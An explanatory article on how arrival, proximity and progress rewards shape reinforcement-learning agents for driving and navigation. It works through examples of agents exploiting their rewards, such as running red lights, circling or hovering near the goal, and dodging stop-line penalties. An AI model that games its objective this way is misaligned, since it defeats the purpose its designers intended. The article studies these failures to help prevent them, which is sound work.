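# Arrival Rewards and Progress Rewards in Autonomous Driving and Navigation, and How Agents Exploit Them

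## How a trip is turned into rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score from a rule its designers wrote. Over many attempts, the training procedure adjusts the program to raise its total score. Researchers use this method to train software that drives cars, mostly in simulators, and software that steers robots to a destination.

Driving is hard to score. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full score might have to weigh: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. It also points out that much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, which is known only at the end. Designers can therefore reward the program once, on arrival, or throughout the trip for being near the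 goal, getting nearer, going fast or saving time. Either choice can allow exploits, meaning behaviour that earns a high score while defeating the designer's purpose.

### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the learning program that controls the car or robot. At each step it receives a state, which describes its situation (position, speed, the colour of the signal ahead), and picks an action, such as braking. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero.

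Each trip is one episode, which ends on arrival, on a failure that stops the trip, or at a time limit. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average return. Only the rewards count in training, so if the designer leaves out passenger comfort, a smooth ride has no advantage over a violent one.

Most systems count late rewards for less than early ones. The discount factor, written γ and usually just below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that a reward at step n counts γⁿ times its face value:

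G = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, up to the last step of the episode.

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return G. Textbooks often start the count one step later, which scales every return by the same factor and changes no comparison. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to training rather than as part of the task, and leave it out when they compare drives. That is reasonable for judging what a designer asked for, but predicting what a trained agent will do requires the discount factor used in its training.

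How an episode ends matters as much as its rewards. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which documents a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the trip reached a state that ends the task, such as the goal or a failure. Truncation means that an external time limit stopped the simulation while the car was still on the road. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the reward still to come from each state. This estimate should be zero after termination, but after truncation it should equal the reward the car would have collected if the trip had continued.

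Programmers easily confuse timeouts with true endings. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, and found only one that handled the difference correctly. If the agent is penalized for every step and the code treats a timeout as a true ending, stalling until time runs out can look like a way to stop the penalties. When the time limit is part of the task, however, as with a delivery due within five minutes, running out of time is a true ending, and the state has to include the time remaining.

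### A ten-block trip with one red light

In an invented example, a car's goal is 10 blocks away, and the car covers one block per step. After block 5, it reaches a traffic light that stays red for 6 steps. If the car waits, it spends steps 6 to 11 at the light and arrives at step 16. If it runs the light, it has a 2% chance of crashing at step 6, which ends the episode. Otherwise, it arrives at step 10.

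Most people would want the car to wait. Whether a trained agent waits depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the termination rule, and the numbers are small enough to work out by hand.

### Five kinds of reward

An arrival reward is a success reward that the agent receives once, when it reaches its goal. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the simplest version, which gives 1 for the step that enters the goal and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor below 1, a state's value under this rule also depends on how many steps away the goal is, because each step of delay shrinks the discounted reward.

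A proximity reward depends on how near the agent is to the goal at each step. If dₙ is the distance left after step n, a simple form is −dₙ, a penalty that shrinks as the car approaches. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward of this kind for a robot arm. The arm receives minus the distance between its fingertip and the target, and +1 for each step the fingertip is inside the target.

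A progress reward is based on the change in distance, dₙ₋₁ − dₙ, or on movement along the route. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) projects the car's position onto the centreline of its lane and rewards the change between successive steps, but only if the car is driving in the correct direction. The direction condition addresses a problem that Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. Many designers use raw distance travelled or speed as a stand-in for progress, and a car can earn reward for either while driving away from its destination. The review recommends using distance along the road to the destination, because straight-line distance ignores the street layout.

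A time penalty is a fixed negative reward, −c, at every step until the episode ends.

A collision penalty is −P if there is a crash and 0 otherwise. Abouelazm and colleagues object that, with a fixed P, a scrape at walking pace incurs the same penalty as a high-speed impact with a pedestrian. They describe one alternative that scales the penalty with the square of the speed, as −x(v² + 0.5). Another starts penalizing the agent before any contact, once the time to collision with another vehicle falls below a threshold.

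Here is what the car in the ten-block trip receives, before discounting, if it waits at the light and c is 1.

| Reward | Formula at step n | Steps 1–5, driving | Steps 6–11, at the light | Steps 12–16, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1 on reaching the goal, else 0 | 0 each | 0 each | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Proximity | −dₙ | −9, −8, −7, −6, −5 | −5 each | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 |
| Progress | dₙ₋₁ − dₙ | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each |
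| Time penalty | −1 | −1 each | −1 each | −1 each |
| Collision penalty | −P on a crash, else 0 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

### Paid often is not the same as informative

Researchers call a reward sparse if it rarely indicates whether the agent is doing better, and dense if it does so at nearly every step. An arrival reward, given only at the end of the trip, is sparse, and a progress reward, given at every step, is dense. A time penalty is also given at every step, but it is sparse because a car receives −1 whether it takes the right turn or the wrong one, so the agent learns nothing from any single penalty. Only the totals differ, with −16 for the trip that waits at the light and −10 for the one that runs it and gets through. Vasan and colleagues accordingly describe a constant −1 until arrival as "an extreme form of sparse reward".

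The driving literature uses the terms "sparse" and "dense" loosely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and labels each reward term as sparse or dense. It labels collision, goal and timeout terms as sparse, and speed and lane-keeping terms as dense. It also labels infraction penalties, such as those for running a red light, as dense. That label might suit a penalty that recurs while a car keeps driving on the wrong side of the road, but a car runs a given red light only once.

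The density of a reward affects how fast an agent learns, but faster learning does not always lead to better final performance. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target, with 30 runs for each reward. The arm learned fastest with the distance-based reward and slowest with the constant −1. After training, though, the arms trained on the constant −1 reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and about twice as fast in the hard version. This result may not carry over to roads, since the arm had no traffic around it and could not cut the penalties short by crashing.

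Some sparse rewards also encourage exploration more than others. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons proved that penalising the agent for every action makes certain goal-finding problems tractable for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Intuitively, if all estimates start at zero, each penalty lowers the estimate for the action just tried, so untried actions look better. A reward that is 0 everywhere except at the goal leaves the estimates unchanged until the agent first reaches the goal, so it doesn't steer the agent towards untried actions.

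### Positive rewards prolong a trip, negative rewards end it

Suppose a designer adds a constant k to the reward at every step. If all episodes last exactly N steps, every undiscounted return shifts by kN and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the ranking may change, because a positive k favours long episodes and a negative k favours short ones. The return gains zero after an episode ends, so stopping early lowers the return of an agent that receives +1 per step and raises it for one that receives −1.

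In the ten-block trip, the proximity rewards −dₙ and 10 − dₙ carry the same information about where the car is. Under −dₙ, the car receives a penalty at every step until it arrives, whereas under 10 − dₙ it receives 5 per step at the red light and 9 per step one block short of the goal. Arriving would end those positive rewards, so this kind of reward encourages circling.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked out the effect for imitation learning, where a second network rewards the agent for moves that resemble an expert's. One common formula for that reward is always positive, and another is always negative. Their example has a start, a middle and a goal state. The expert goes straight through, but an imitator could step back from the middle to the start once before finishing. With γ = 0.99, the positive formula gives about 0.3 for the first move,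 about 0 for stepping back and about 0.477 for the final move. With these values, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the agent does better by departing from a perfect demonstration. The direct path would win only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the final move earns, and it earns more than 60%.

The negative formula has the opposite fault. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these faults survival bias and termination bias, and reports that agents with the always-negative reward failed to learn the task when the environment offered several ways for an episode to end. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for both biases. Two of its tasks are identical except that every step gives a reward of +1 in one and −1 in the other. In both, the agent can either move back and forth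 between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. An algorithm with either bias does well on one task and badly on the other.

The sign of the per-step reward determines whether the agent gains from a longer or a shorter episode, and the termination rule determines how it can shorten one. If only arrival ends the episode, a time penalty rewards faster arrival. If a crash ends it too, the agent can also stop the penalty by crashing. Without discounting, an agent m steps from the goal gets a return of A − cm for driving on and −P for crashing at once, where c is the time penalty per step, A is the arrival reward and P is the collision penalty. Crashing is therefore the better choice whenever cm is greater than A + P. A designer can make that less likely by raising A or P or lowering c, or can let the episode continue after a crash.

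Vasan and colleagues continue the episode after a timeout, so their robot cannot avoid further penalties by failing to arrive. When time runs out, the robot moves to a new starting position, receives an extra penalty for the reset, and continues to lose one point per step. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

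The termination rule can change which behavior a formula rewards. The same paper also tests a reward of +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, in episodes that always last 1,000 steps. Because the episode continues after the arm reaches the target, this formula rewards staying there as well as getting there, even though it looks like an arrival reward.

### What current research pays for

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The progress terms they find are arrival rewards, time penalties, penalties for standing still, and rewards for distance or speed, often measured against a fixed target speed. Most of the papers just add the terms up, while others first multiply each term by a hand-tuned weight. There is little guidance on what the weights should be.

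Going by the references that Delavari and colleagues list for each term in their CARLA review, about 70 papers penalise collisions, about 60 reward or penalise speed, and about 40 penalise drifting from the lane centre. Only 26 give a goal reward, 14 reward travel towards the goal, and seven penalise infractions. A collision ends the episode in nearly 60 papers, and a traffic violation does so in eight. Eleven papers end the episode if the car fails to move for some time, typically 30 to 60 seconds. In most of these set-ups, running the light in the ten-block trip would carry no penalty unless the agent crashed, although many of the tasks, such as highway lane changes, have no lights to run.

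Published papers don't always give enough detail to work out what their reward favours. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. They had to write to request the missing details for the other nine.

Recent work still builds on the same parts. The 2026 paper on kinematics-aware models adds a speed term, a lane-offset penalty and a terminal reward or penalty to its progress reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, trains two identical networks with different rewards. The simple reward has coefficients of 2.0 for reaching the goal and 0.5 each for collisions and for leaving the road. The complex one keeps the 2.0, raises both penalties to 3.0 and adds small terms for comfort, lane position, speed and reversing, along with a time-step term of 0.000025. If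 the time-step term is a fixed penalty per step, it would take 80,000 steps to cancel out the goal reward.

Trained models now supply some of the rewards. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for refining driving models after initial training, separates rewards that apply fixed rules to collisions, progress and smoothness from rewards that come from a trained model, which can cover qualities that are hard to write as rules. In *DriveReward* (2026), a vision-language model predicts the score that a driving plan would get on the NAVSIM benchmark, and that prediction becomes the reward. Adding the model's judgements to a rule-based reward made several driving systems safer and slightly less efficient.

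## Rewards paid only on arrival

With an arrival reward, the designer specifies the outcome and leaves the route, speed and manoeuvres to the agent. The agent cannot accumulate reward by circling near the goal, because it receives a single reward, on arrival. The reward is also easy to write down. Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021), in *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, trained a car in CARLA with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal within the time limit and 0 otherwise. They argue that rewarding speed, heading or lane position in every frame effectively gives the agent an expert to imitate, and so keeps it from discovering better ways to drive.

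Many researchers also believe that sparse rewards are harder to exploit. *Aquatic Navigation* (Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara, 2024) describes sparse rewards as "more robust against reward hacking" (a common name for exploits). The paper doesn't test this, and its experiment could not have settled it because the underwater robot never reached its goal with a sparse reward. The claim seems partly right, since an arrival reward rules out exploits that depend on collecting reward along the way. But the agent can still arrive by means the designer would reject, or meet the program's definition of arrival without doing what the designer meant. Discounting also gives the agent an incentive to arrive sooner.

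### Discounting and the red light

Suppose the car in the ten-block trip receives 100 on arrival and nothing else. Without discounting, waiting at the light returns 100. Running it returns 98 on average, because 2% of those trips end in a crash, so the agent does better by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the order changes:

- Waiting: 100 × 0.99¹⁶ = 85.1
- Running the light: 0.98 × 100 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.6

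Although the agent has no explicit instruction to hurry, discounting reduces its arrival reward by 5.9% if it waits six steps at a light. It therefore gains by running any light where the chance of a crash is below 5.9%. If the chance is 2%, waiting is better only when the discount factor is above about 0.9966.

A collision penalty can make obeying the light return more than running it. The crash comes at step 6 in 2% of the trips that run the light, so a penalty P lowers their average return by 0.02 × 0.99⁶ × P, or about 0.0188P. To overcome the gap of 3.48, P has to exceed about 185, nearly twice the arrival reward. Designers often choose a smaller penalty. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives its driving agents +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. At that ratio P would be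 100 in the example, and running the light would still have the higher average return, 86.7 compared with 85.1.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor, because discounting applies once per step. Agarwal and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 with ten steps per second. A six-second wait at a red light then takes 60 steps and reduces the arrival reward by 45%, so an agent would get more reward on average by running the light than by waiting, even if it crashed four times in ten.

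Agarwal and colleagues' car had no other traffic to hit, but it still drove slowly. It averaged 10.5 km/h, just above the 9 km/h it needed to cover 100 metres within the 40-second limit, although doubling its speed would have multiplied the discounted reward more than fivefold. They attribute the low speed to the time limit and expect a shorter limit to make the car faster. They also stopped training as soon as the car could manage 100-metre goals, which took fewer than 600 episodes. Calculations like the one above identify the behaviour that gets the higher return, but an agent with little training may not have found it yet.

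### Arriving by the wrong means

The same car learned to move to one side of the road before a turn and then take the turn from the inside. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks driving rules, but they count it as a success of the method because a penalty for distance from the lane centre would have prevented the car from saving time this way. The behaviour is an exploit only if the designer wanted a car for ordinary roads rather than for racing, and the reward did not distinguish between these goals.

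Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent whose only aim is to arrive safely may drive backwards, move sideways or keep to the wrong side of the road. The examples they give from their own agents are milder, with some driving aggressively through narrow gaps where other drivers would wait. These agents had trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles, so every car shared the same conventions. They collided in 1.0% of test scenarios when driving among themselves, and caused a collision in 2.1% when driving among replayed recordings of human traffic.

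To correct this, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the agent during self-play for departing from that network's choices. Collisions caused by the agent fell to 0.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The human data therefore improved how the agent dealt with other drivers more than it improved overall safety.

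Designers can also rule out bad methods by penalising each offence, but an agent can exploit those penalties too. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each car received 0.25 for every waypoint it reached, with waypoints about five seconds apart, and a penalty for crossing a stop line on red. The reward also included small per-step terms for things such as lane position and comfort. In the simulator, each stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection.

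The team then tested the cars in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their models. In about 16% of them, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line, which the training reward didn't penalize. In the other 84%, the light had changed after the car crossed the line but before it was fully inside the intersection, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward didn't. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the intersection on red. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with what they believe is a very similar reward, ran hardly any red lights, so training doesn't necessarily find the loophole.

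### Exploiting the definition of arrival

The program usually counts the car as arrived when its distance to the goal falls below some tolerance. Because the reward is discounted, the car earns the most by finishing at the first point within that tolerance. If the ten-block trip counted as complete one block early, the car that waits at the light would collect 86.0 instead of 85.1, and it would gain nothing by driving the last block. If the program checks only position, the car also gains nothing by braking, because crossing the goal at full speed counts as arriving.

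Vasan and colleagues trained arms to reach a target with the fingertip. Their minimum-time reward is −1 per step until arrival, and the episode ends only when the fingertip reaches the target at near-zero velocity. They also trained arms with two rewards that check position but not velocity: a distance-based "guiding" reward and a "contact" reward of +1 per step inside the target. When tested under the minimum-time task's stricter arrival condition, these arms struggled to slow down enough to meet it. Both rewards had given them reward for every step inside the target, whether or not they came to rest.

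A car's angle of arrival also matters. Agarwal and colleagues counted a goal as reached only if the car was within 1 metre of it and within 15 degrees of the road's direction. When they removed these conditions, the car still progressed to 100-metre goals in training, though it drove more slowly. On unfamiliar roads it then reached 20-metre goals in 87% of runs but 100-metre goals in only 11%, against 82% to 90% for cars trained with the conditions. This is probably because a car that may finish at any angle never learns to follow a path it can continue from.

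Wheeled robots with cameras often need an arrival test based on the image rather than on position. In one of Vasan and colleagues' tasks, a small mobile robot called Create counts as having arrived when a green sticky note fills at least 20% of its camera image. In another, an Anki Vector robot counts as having arrived when the symbol on its charger is centred and fills about 25% of the image. A bigger note further away would also pass the first test. That is harmless in a laboratory with notes of one size, but less so in a building where the robot might find other green objects.

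Stricter tests close such loopholes but make learning harder. In *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform*, Szép, Lauenburg and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to put its hand near a cylinder in a single movement. It learned well with a tolerance of 15 or 10 centimetres but hardly at all with 5, because it then succeeded too rarely.

### Why the first success is hard to find

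An agent that never reaches its goal gets a return of zero from every trip, so it has nothing to learn from. Suppose the ten-block trip had three turns to choose from at every block, only one of them correct, and the episode ended after ten steps. An agent choosing at random would arrive on average once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, trips.

Two features of the task could be to blame here: few actions lead to the reward, and the reward comes late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate them in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent makes a fixed number of moves and gets a high reward only if it ends up close to a target. Let E be the square of its starting error, measured in units of the effective target size, which grows with both the target and the amount of random variation in the agent's moves. When E is large, the learning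 time is proportional to

e^(E/2) / E.

By this formula, an agent whose first attempts miss the target by six times its size needs about 9,800 times as long to learn as one whose attempts miss by four times its size. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of moves before the reward matters much less, because a late reward only adds a shorter second phase, in which an agent that already hits the target straightens its path.

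This model suggests that delay is not the main problem with arrival rewards, but it leaves out much of what happens in driving. It averages over so many episodes that chance plays no part in the updates, and it has no obstacles. On a road, every extra junction is another opportunity to go wrong, so a longer trip makes success rarer as well as delaying the reward. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that earn more than the usual reward, and argues that a low density alone does not reliably indicate a hard task. For example, an empty straight road with one reward at the end has a low reward density, but the agent only has to keep driving.

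Vasan and colleagues propose a test, run before training, of whether an agent is likely to learn from a reward paid only on arrival. The agent acts at random for 20,000 steps, and they consider an average of ten hits on the goal sufficient. The figure comes from how their algorithm learns. It stores the last 100,000 steps and draws 256 of them at random for each update, so at that hit rate about one update in eight includes a step that reached the goal.

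The number of hits depends on the time limit. With a camera-guided Franka arm, limits of 75 and 150 steps gave about 13 hits, but a limit of 750 steps gave only 8, since an agent that wanders into an unhelpful position stays there until the reset. In simulation, the time limits that produced more hits also produced better learning. The team then set up four tasks on real robots (a UR5 arm, the Franka arm, Create and Vector) so that each passed the ten-hit threshold, and ran each task five times. All four robots learned from scratch using camera images. Create averaged 19 hits and trained on 1.25 hours of driving, while Vector averaged 11 and needed 4.4 hours. These results suggest that ten hits are enough for tasks of this kind. They are weaker evidence about what happens below ten, because the team chose the set-ups to pass.

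On the trip with three possible turns at each block, a random agent taking ten steps per trip would reach the goal about once in 590,000 steps. That is about 300 times less often than this rule requires.

The same pattern appears well outside robotics. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model to solve puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model already solved 66.1% of mazes before this training, and its success rate rose to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a dot-connecting puzzle, its success rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

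### Remedies for rare success

The most direct remedy is a curriculum, in which the agent starts with easy goals and moves on to harder ones. Agarwal and colleagues began with goals 1 metre away. Each success moved the next goal 1 metre further and each failure moved it 1 metre closer, up to 100 metres. The success rate at 100 metres on unfamiliar roads fell to 2% when failures no longer brought the goal closer, and to zero when every episode had the same time limit instead of one that grew with the distance. The team had to train separate policies for driving straight, turning left and turning right, because a single policy stalled at about 40 metres. After training, the cars reached goals 300 metres away, three times the longest training distance, in 41% to 51% of runs.

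A curriculum can also loosen the success test at first instead of moving the goal. Szép and colleagues start with a wide tolerance and shrink it as the arm improves, and Vasan and colleagues demonstrated the same idea on their two real arms. This keeps early success from being rare even when the final test is strict.

Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from failed trips. Suppose a car heads for the station but ends up at the library. The trip earns 0 because the car missed its goal. The training program stores a second copy of the trip with the library as the goal, and the final step of that copy earns 1. Since the agent receives the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching the library can help it reach other places, including the station. Szép and colleagues cite a tenfold speed-up from this method on simulated robot tasks. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering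 and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes a mobile robot that used it to learn to navigate among moving obstacles, first in simulation and then in a real test area.

The method needs a task in which many places could serve as the goal, and Vasan and colleagues note that it has had limited use with robots that work from camera images. Another drawback for driving is that a relabelled trip to the library counts as a success even if the car ran a red light on the way, unless the reward includes a separate penalty for that.

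A designer can let the agent skip the stage of random exploration by first training the policy to copy recorded trips, or by starting from a hand-written controller, and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Cornelisse and colleagues used 30 minutes of human driving for a different purpose, since their agents already reached their goals without it.

Those agents managed that largely through extensive practice. They trained on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. With no human data and only +1 and −1 as rewards, they learned to reach their goals without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of tests among replayed human traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) had already reported that agents trained at scale could consistently reach a target position, stay on the road and avoid collisions.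 Sparse rewards are now practical for driving in simulation. But the scenarios in the 2026 study last nine seconds, so the goal is never far away, and the result is weak evidence that sparse rewards would work for a journey across town.

Extra reward terms can also hinder the first success. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) trained agents first on the terms that help with the task, and added terms for smoothness, energy use and the like only once progress had levelled off. On a mobile robot, average success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The task terms can include dense ones, so this isn't a test of arrival rewards, but the same order of training would suit a designer who wants to add comfort or efficiency terms to an arrival reward.

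### Sparse and dense rewards on the same robot

Vasan and colleagues' comparison on the simulated arm is the most thorough of its kind. They used one algorithm with the same settings for all three rewards and tested every arm on 500 episodes. The minimum-time arms learned most slowly but ended up two to three times as fast as the others and stayed on the target longer. Scored by the guiding reward, they matched the arms trained on it in the easy task and beat them in the hard one. On the two real arms, minimum-time training gave only a marginal speed advantage, and the team did not compare rewards on the wheeled robots.

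Strictly speaking, −1 per step is a time penalty. With discounting, however, it amounts to an arrival reward as long as only arrival ends the episode. For a trip of N steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to

−(γ + γ² + … + γᴺ) = −99 + 99γᴺ,

which is an arrival reward of 99 minus a constant. Both rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, although the agent may explore differently under each. The equivalence fails once a crash can also end the episode and stop the penalties.

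It is less clear that sparsity produced the better arms. The contact reward is also sparse, but arms trained on it did worse than the minimum-time arms and about as well as the guiding-reward arms, or slightly better. Only the minimum-time version ended the episode on arrival and required the arm to stop, and either of those could account for much of the difference.

For an arm in empty space, the fastest movement is also the one the designer wants, but a car finishes the ten-block trip fastest by running the light. The arm results are therefore poor evidence that a car trained this way would drive well. They are better evidence that early progress is a bad guide to final quality and that chance successes before training are a good sign.

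Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared two rewards by training the same simulated racing drone with each. The dense reward was for progress towards the next gate, and the sparse reward was for passing gates and completing laps. They flew each trained drone 50 times over three laps.

| Track | Progress reward: average lap, success | Gate and lap reward: average lap, success |
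|---|---|---|
| Simpler track, clear | 4.76 s, 100% | 5.29 s, 100% |
| Simpler track, obstacles | no laps, 0% | 5.72 s, 98% |
| Complex track, clear | 5.68 s, 98% | 6.42 s, 94% |
| Complex track, obstacles | no laps, 0% | 10.08 s, 0% |

On tracks without obstacles, the progress reward produced faster drones than the sparse reward. But the obstacles forced drones to move away from the next gate before they could reach it, which the progress reward penalises. The sparse reward does not penalise this detour, and that was enough on the simpler track. On the complex track, the drone trained with the sparse reward completed a few laps but never three in a row. Pasumarti and colleagues got much better results by training two drones against each other, with a larger reward for whichever passed the gate or finished the lap first. These drones won 91% of their simulated races on average, including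 races on the tracks with obstacles.

The underwater robot of Corsi and colleagues learned to get through a cave with a dense reward but never reached the goal with a sparse one. The collision penalty may have caused this failure as much as the sparsity did. The sparse reward gave +10 for the goal, −10 for a collision and −1 for running out of time, while the dense reward gave +500 for the goal and only −0.01 for a collision. Under the sparse reward, an attempt that ends either at the goal or in a collision has a higher expected reward than staying still until time runs out only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. A robot that has just started training would therefore do better to stay still.

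In some tasks, the choice between an arrival reward and a dense reward affects only the training time. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that rotates a crystal into position for a measurement. The agent learned more slowly with −1 per step and +100 at the target than with a dense reward, but it eventually performed equally well.

A designer can also measure success by arrival and have a computer search for the dense reward that best achieves it. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) did this for an indoor robot, using a reward that combined six terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and turning speed. The search trained 1,000 agents with different weights and network sizes, and chose the weights by how often the robot arrived. By that measure, the best agent scored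 0.90 in training, against 0.54 for an agent with hand-tuned weights. The gap was much smaller in unfamiliar buildings, at 89% against 86.5%, but the hand-tuned robot twirled as it moved, alternating between forward and reverse, and coped worse with sensor noise.

Even this arrangement depends on how arrival is defined. For a second task, following a path, Chiang and colleagues scored each agent by the share of waypoints it reached, and let the search adjust how close the agent had to get for a waypoint to count. The search could have raised the score by widening this radius, but there is little sign that it did. It settled on 37 centimetres for a robot about 30 centimetres wide, and the robot completed 98.7% of its paths in new buildings.

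## Rewards for being near the goal or moving toward it

An agent that never reaches its goal learns nothing from an arrival reward, so designers often reward it along the way as well. The agent can then learn from its first trip, but it can also earn reward without arriving. If it can earn the same reward repeatedly, it may collect more by never finishing. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that circles to collect reward for progress, which they call "a common learnable loophole".

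The exploit depends on the reward. An agent that earns reward for being near the goal can stop just short of it. If it earns reward for each step closer, it can step back and take the same step again. If it earns reward for speed, or for hitting targets that reappear, it can loop anywhere and ignore the goal.

Suppose the car in the ten-block trip has passed the light and is one block from its goal. The discount factor is 0.99, arrival ends the episode, and there is no time limit. How large must the arrival reward be for finishing to be the better choice?

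### Stopping one block short

Let the reward at each step be 10 minus the distance left. One block short of the goal, the car receives 9 for every step it waits. If it waits forever, its return is

9(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 9γ/(1 − γ) = 891.

If it drives on, it receives 10 for the last step, plus the arrival reward A, and then nothing more. That return is γ(10 + A). Dividing both returns by γ, driving on is better only if

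10 + A > 9/(1 − γ) = 900,

so A has to exceed 890. An arrival reward of 100 looks generous next to per-step rewards of at most 10, but with it the car does best by parking one block away for good. A vehicle that cannot stop would circle instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example of a drone that earns reward for covering users and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

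Using minus the distance as the reward instead removes the incentive to hover. But like any per-step penalty, it gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, even by crashing. The designer can also let the episode continue after arrival, so that a car parked at the goal receives 10 per step and a car one block short receives 9. This works if the task is to reach a place and stay there.

### Going back and forth

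Now let the car receive 1 for each step that brings it closer and 0 for any other step. From one block away, it can step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat. The rewards fall on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on:

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = 49.25.

Driving on returns γ(1 + A). It is the better choice only if

A > γ/(1 − γ²) − 1 = 48.7.

After each pair of steps, the car returns to the same position and faces the same choice. If stepping back is better once, it is better every time, so the car never reaches the goal.

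A reward for speed gives the car 1 for every block it drives, in any direction. A car that circles a city block forever therefore earns a discounted total of 99. Delaying arrival by one step is worth γ(1 + A), where A is the arrival reward, so A has to exceed 99 for arriving immediately to be the better choice. With no arrival reward, the ten-block trip earns 10 points before discounting, and a circling car passes that total on its eleventh step.

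| The car earns | Best way to avoid finishing | Arrival reward needed, γ = 0.99 | Arrival reward needed, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minus the distance, each step | Wait one block short | 890 | 8,990 |
| 1 for each step closer, 0 otherwise | Shuttle back and forth | 49 | 499 |
| 1 for each block driven | Circle a city block | 99 | 999 |

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a reward for moving toward the goal in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent started in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid, the goal was in the bottom right, and each move right or down earned 1. The discount factor was 0.99, and an episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 100 episodes the agent got worse at reaching the goal, because it discovered it could collect the reward by moving in a cycle. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues rebuilt this grid in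 *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) and list the arrival reward as 1, far below the 49 or so needed to make finishing worth more than cycling.

### Why a larger arrival reward is a fragile fix

Raising the arrival reward far enough can stop a car from circling, but the amount needed depends on settings that people change for other reasons. For example, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps so that the agent gives more weight to distant events, makes the required reward about ten times as large.

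Without discounting or a time limit, no arrival reward is large enough to outweigh progress rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly for a net gain. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a short row of states with a goal at the end that gives a reward of 100. Every ordinary move carries a penalty of 1, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. The agent then earns 2 for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. After a little over 100 repetitions, it has earned more than the goal reward. A time limit caps the gain, but the arrival reward then has to grow with the limit. An undiscounted agent that gains 1 every two steps collects 50 in a 100-step episode and 500 in a 1,000-step one.

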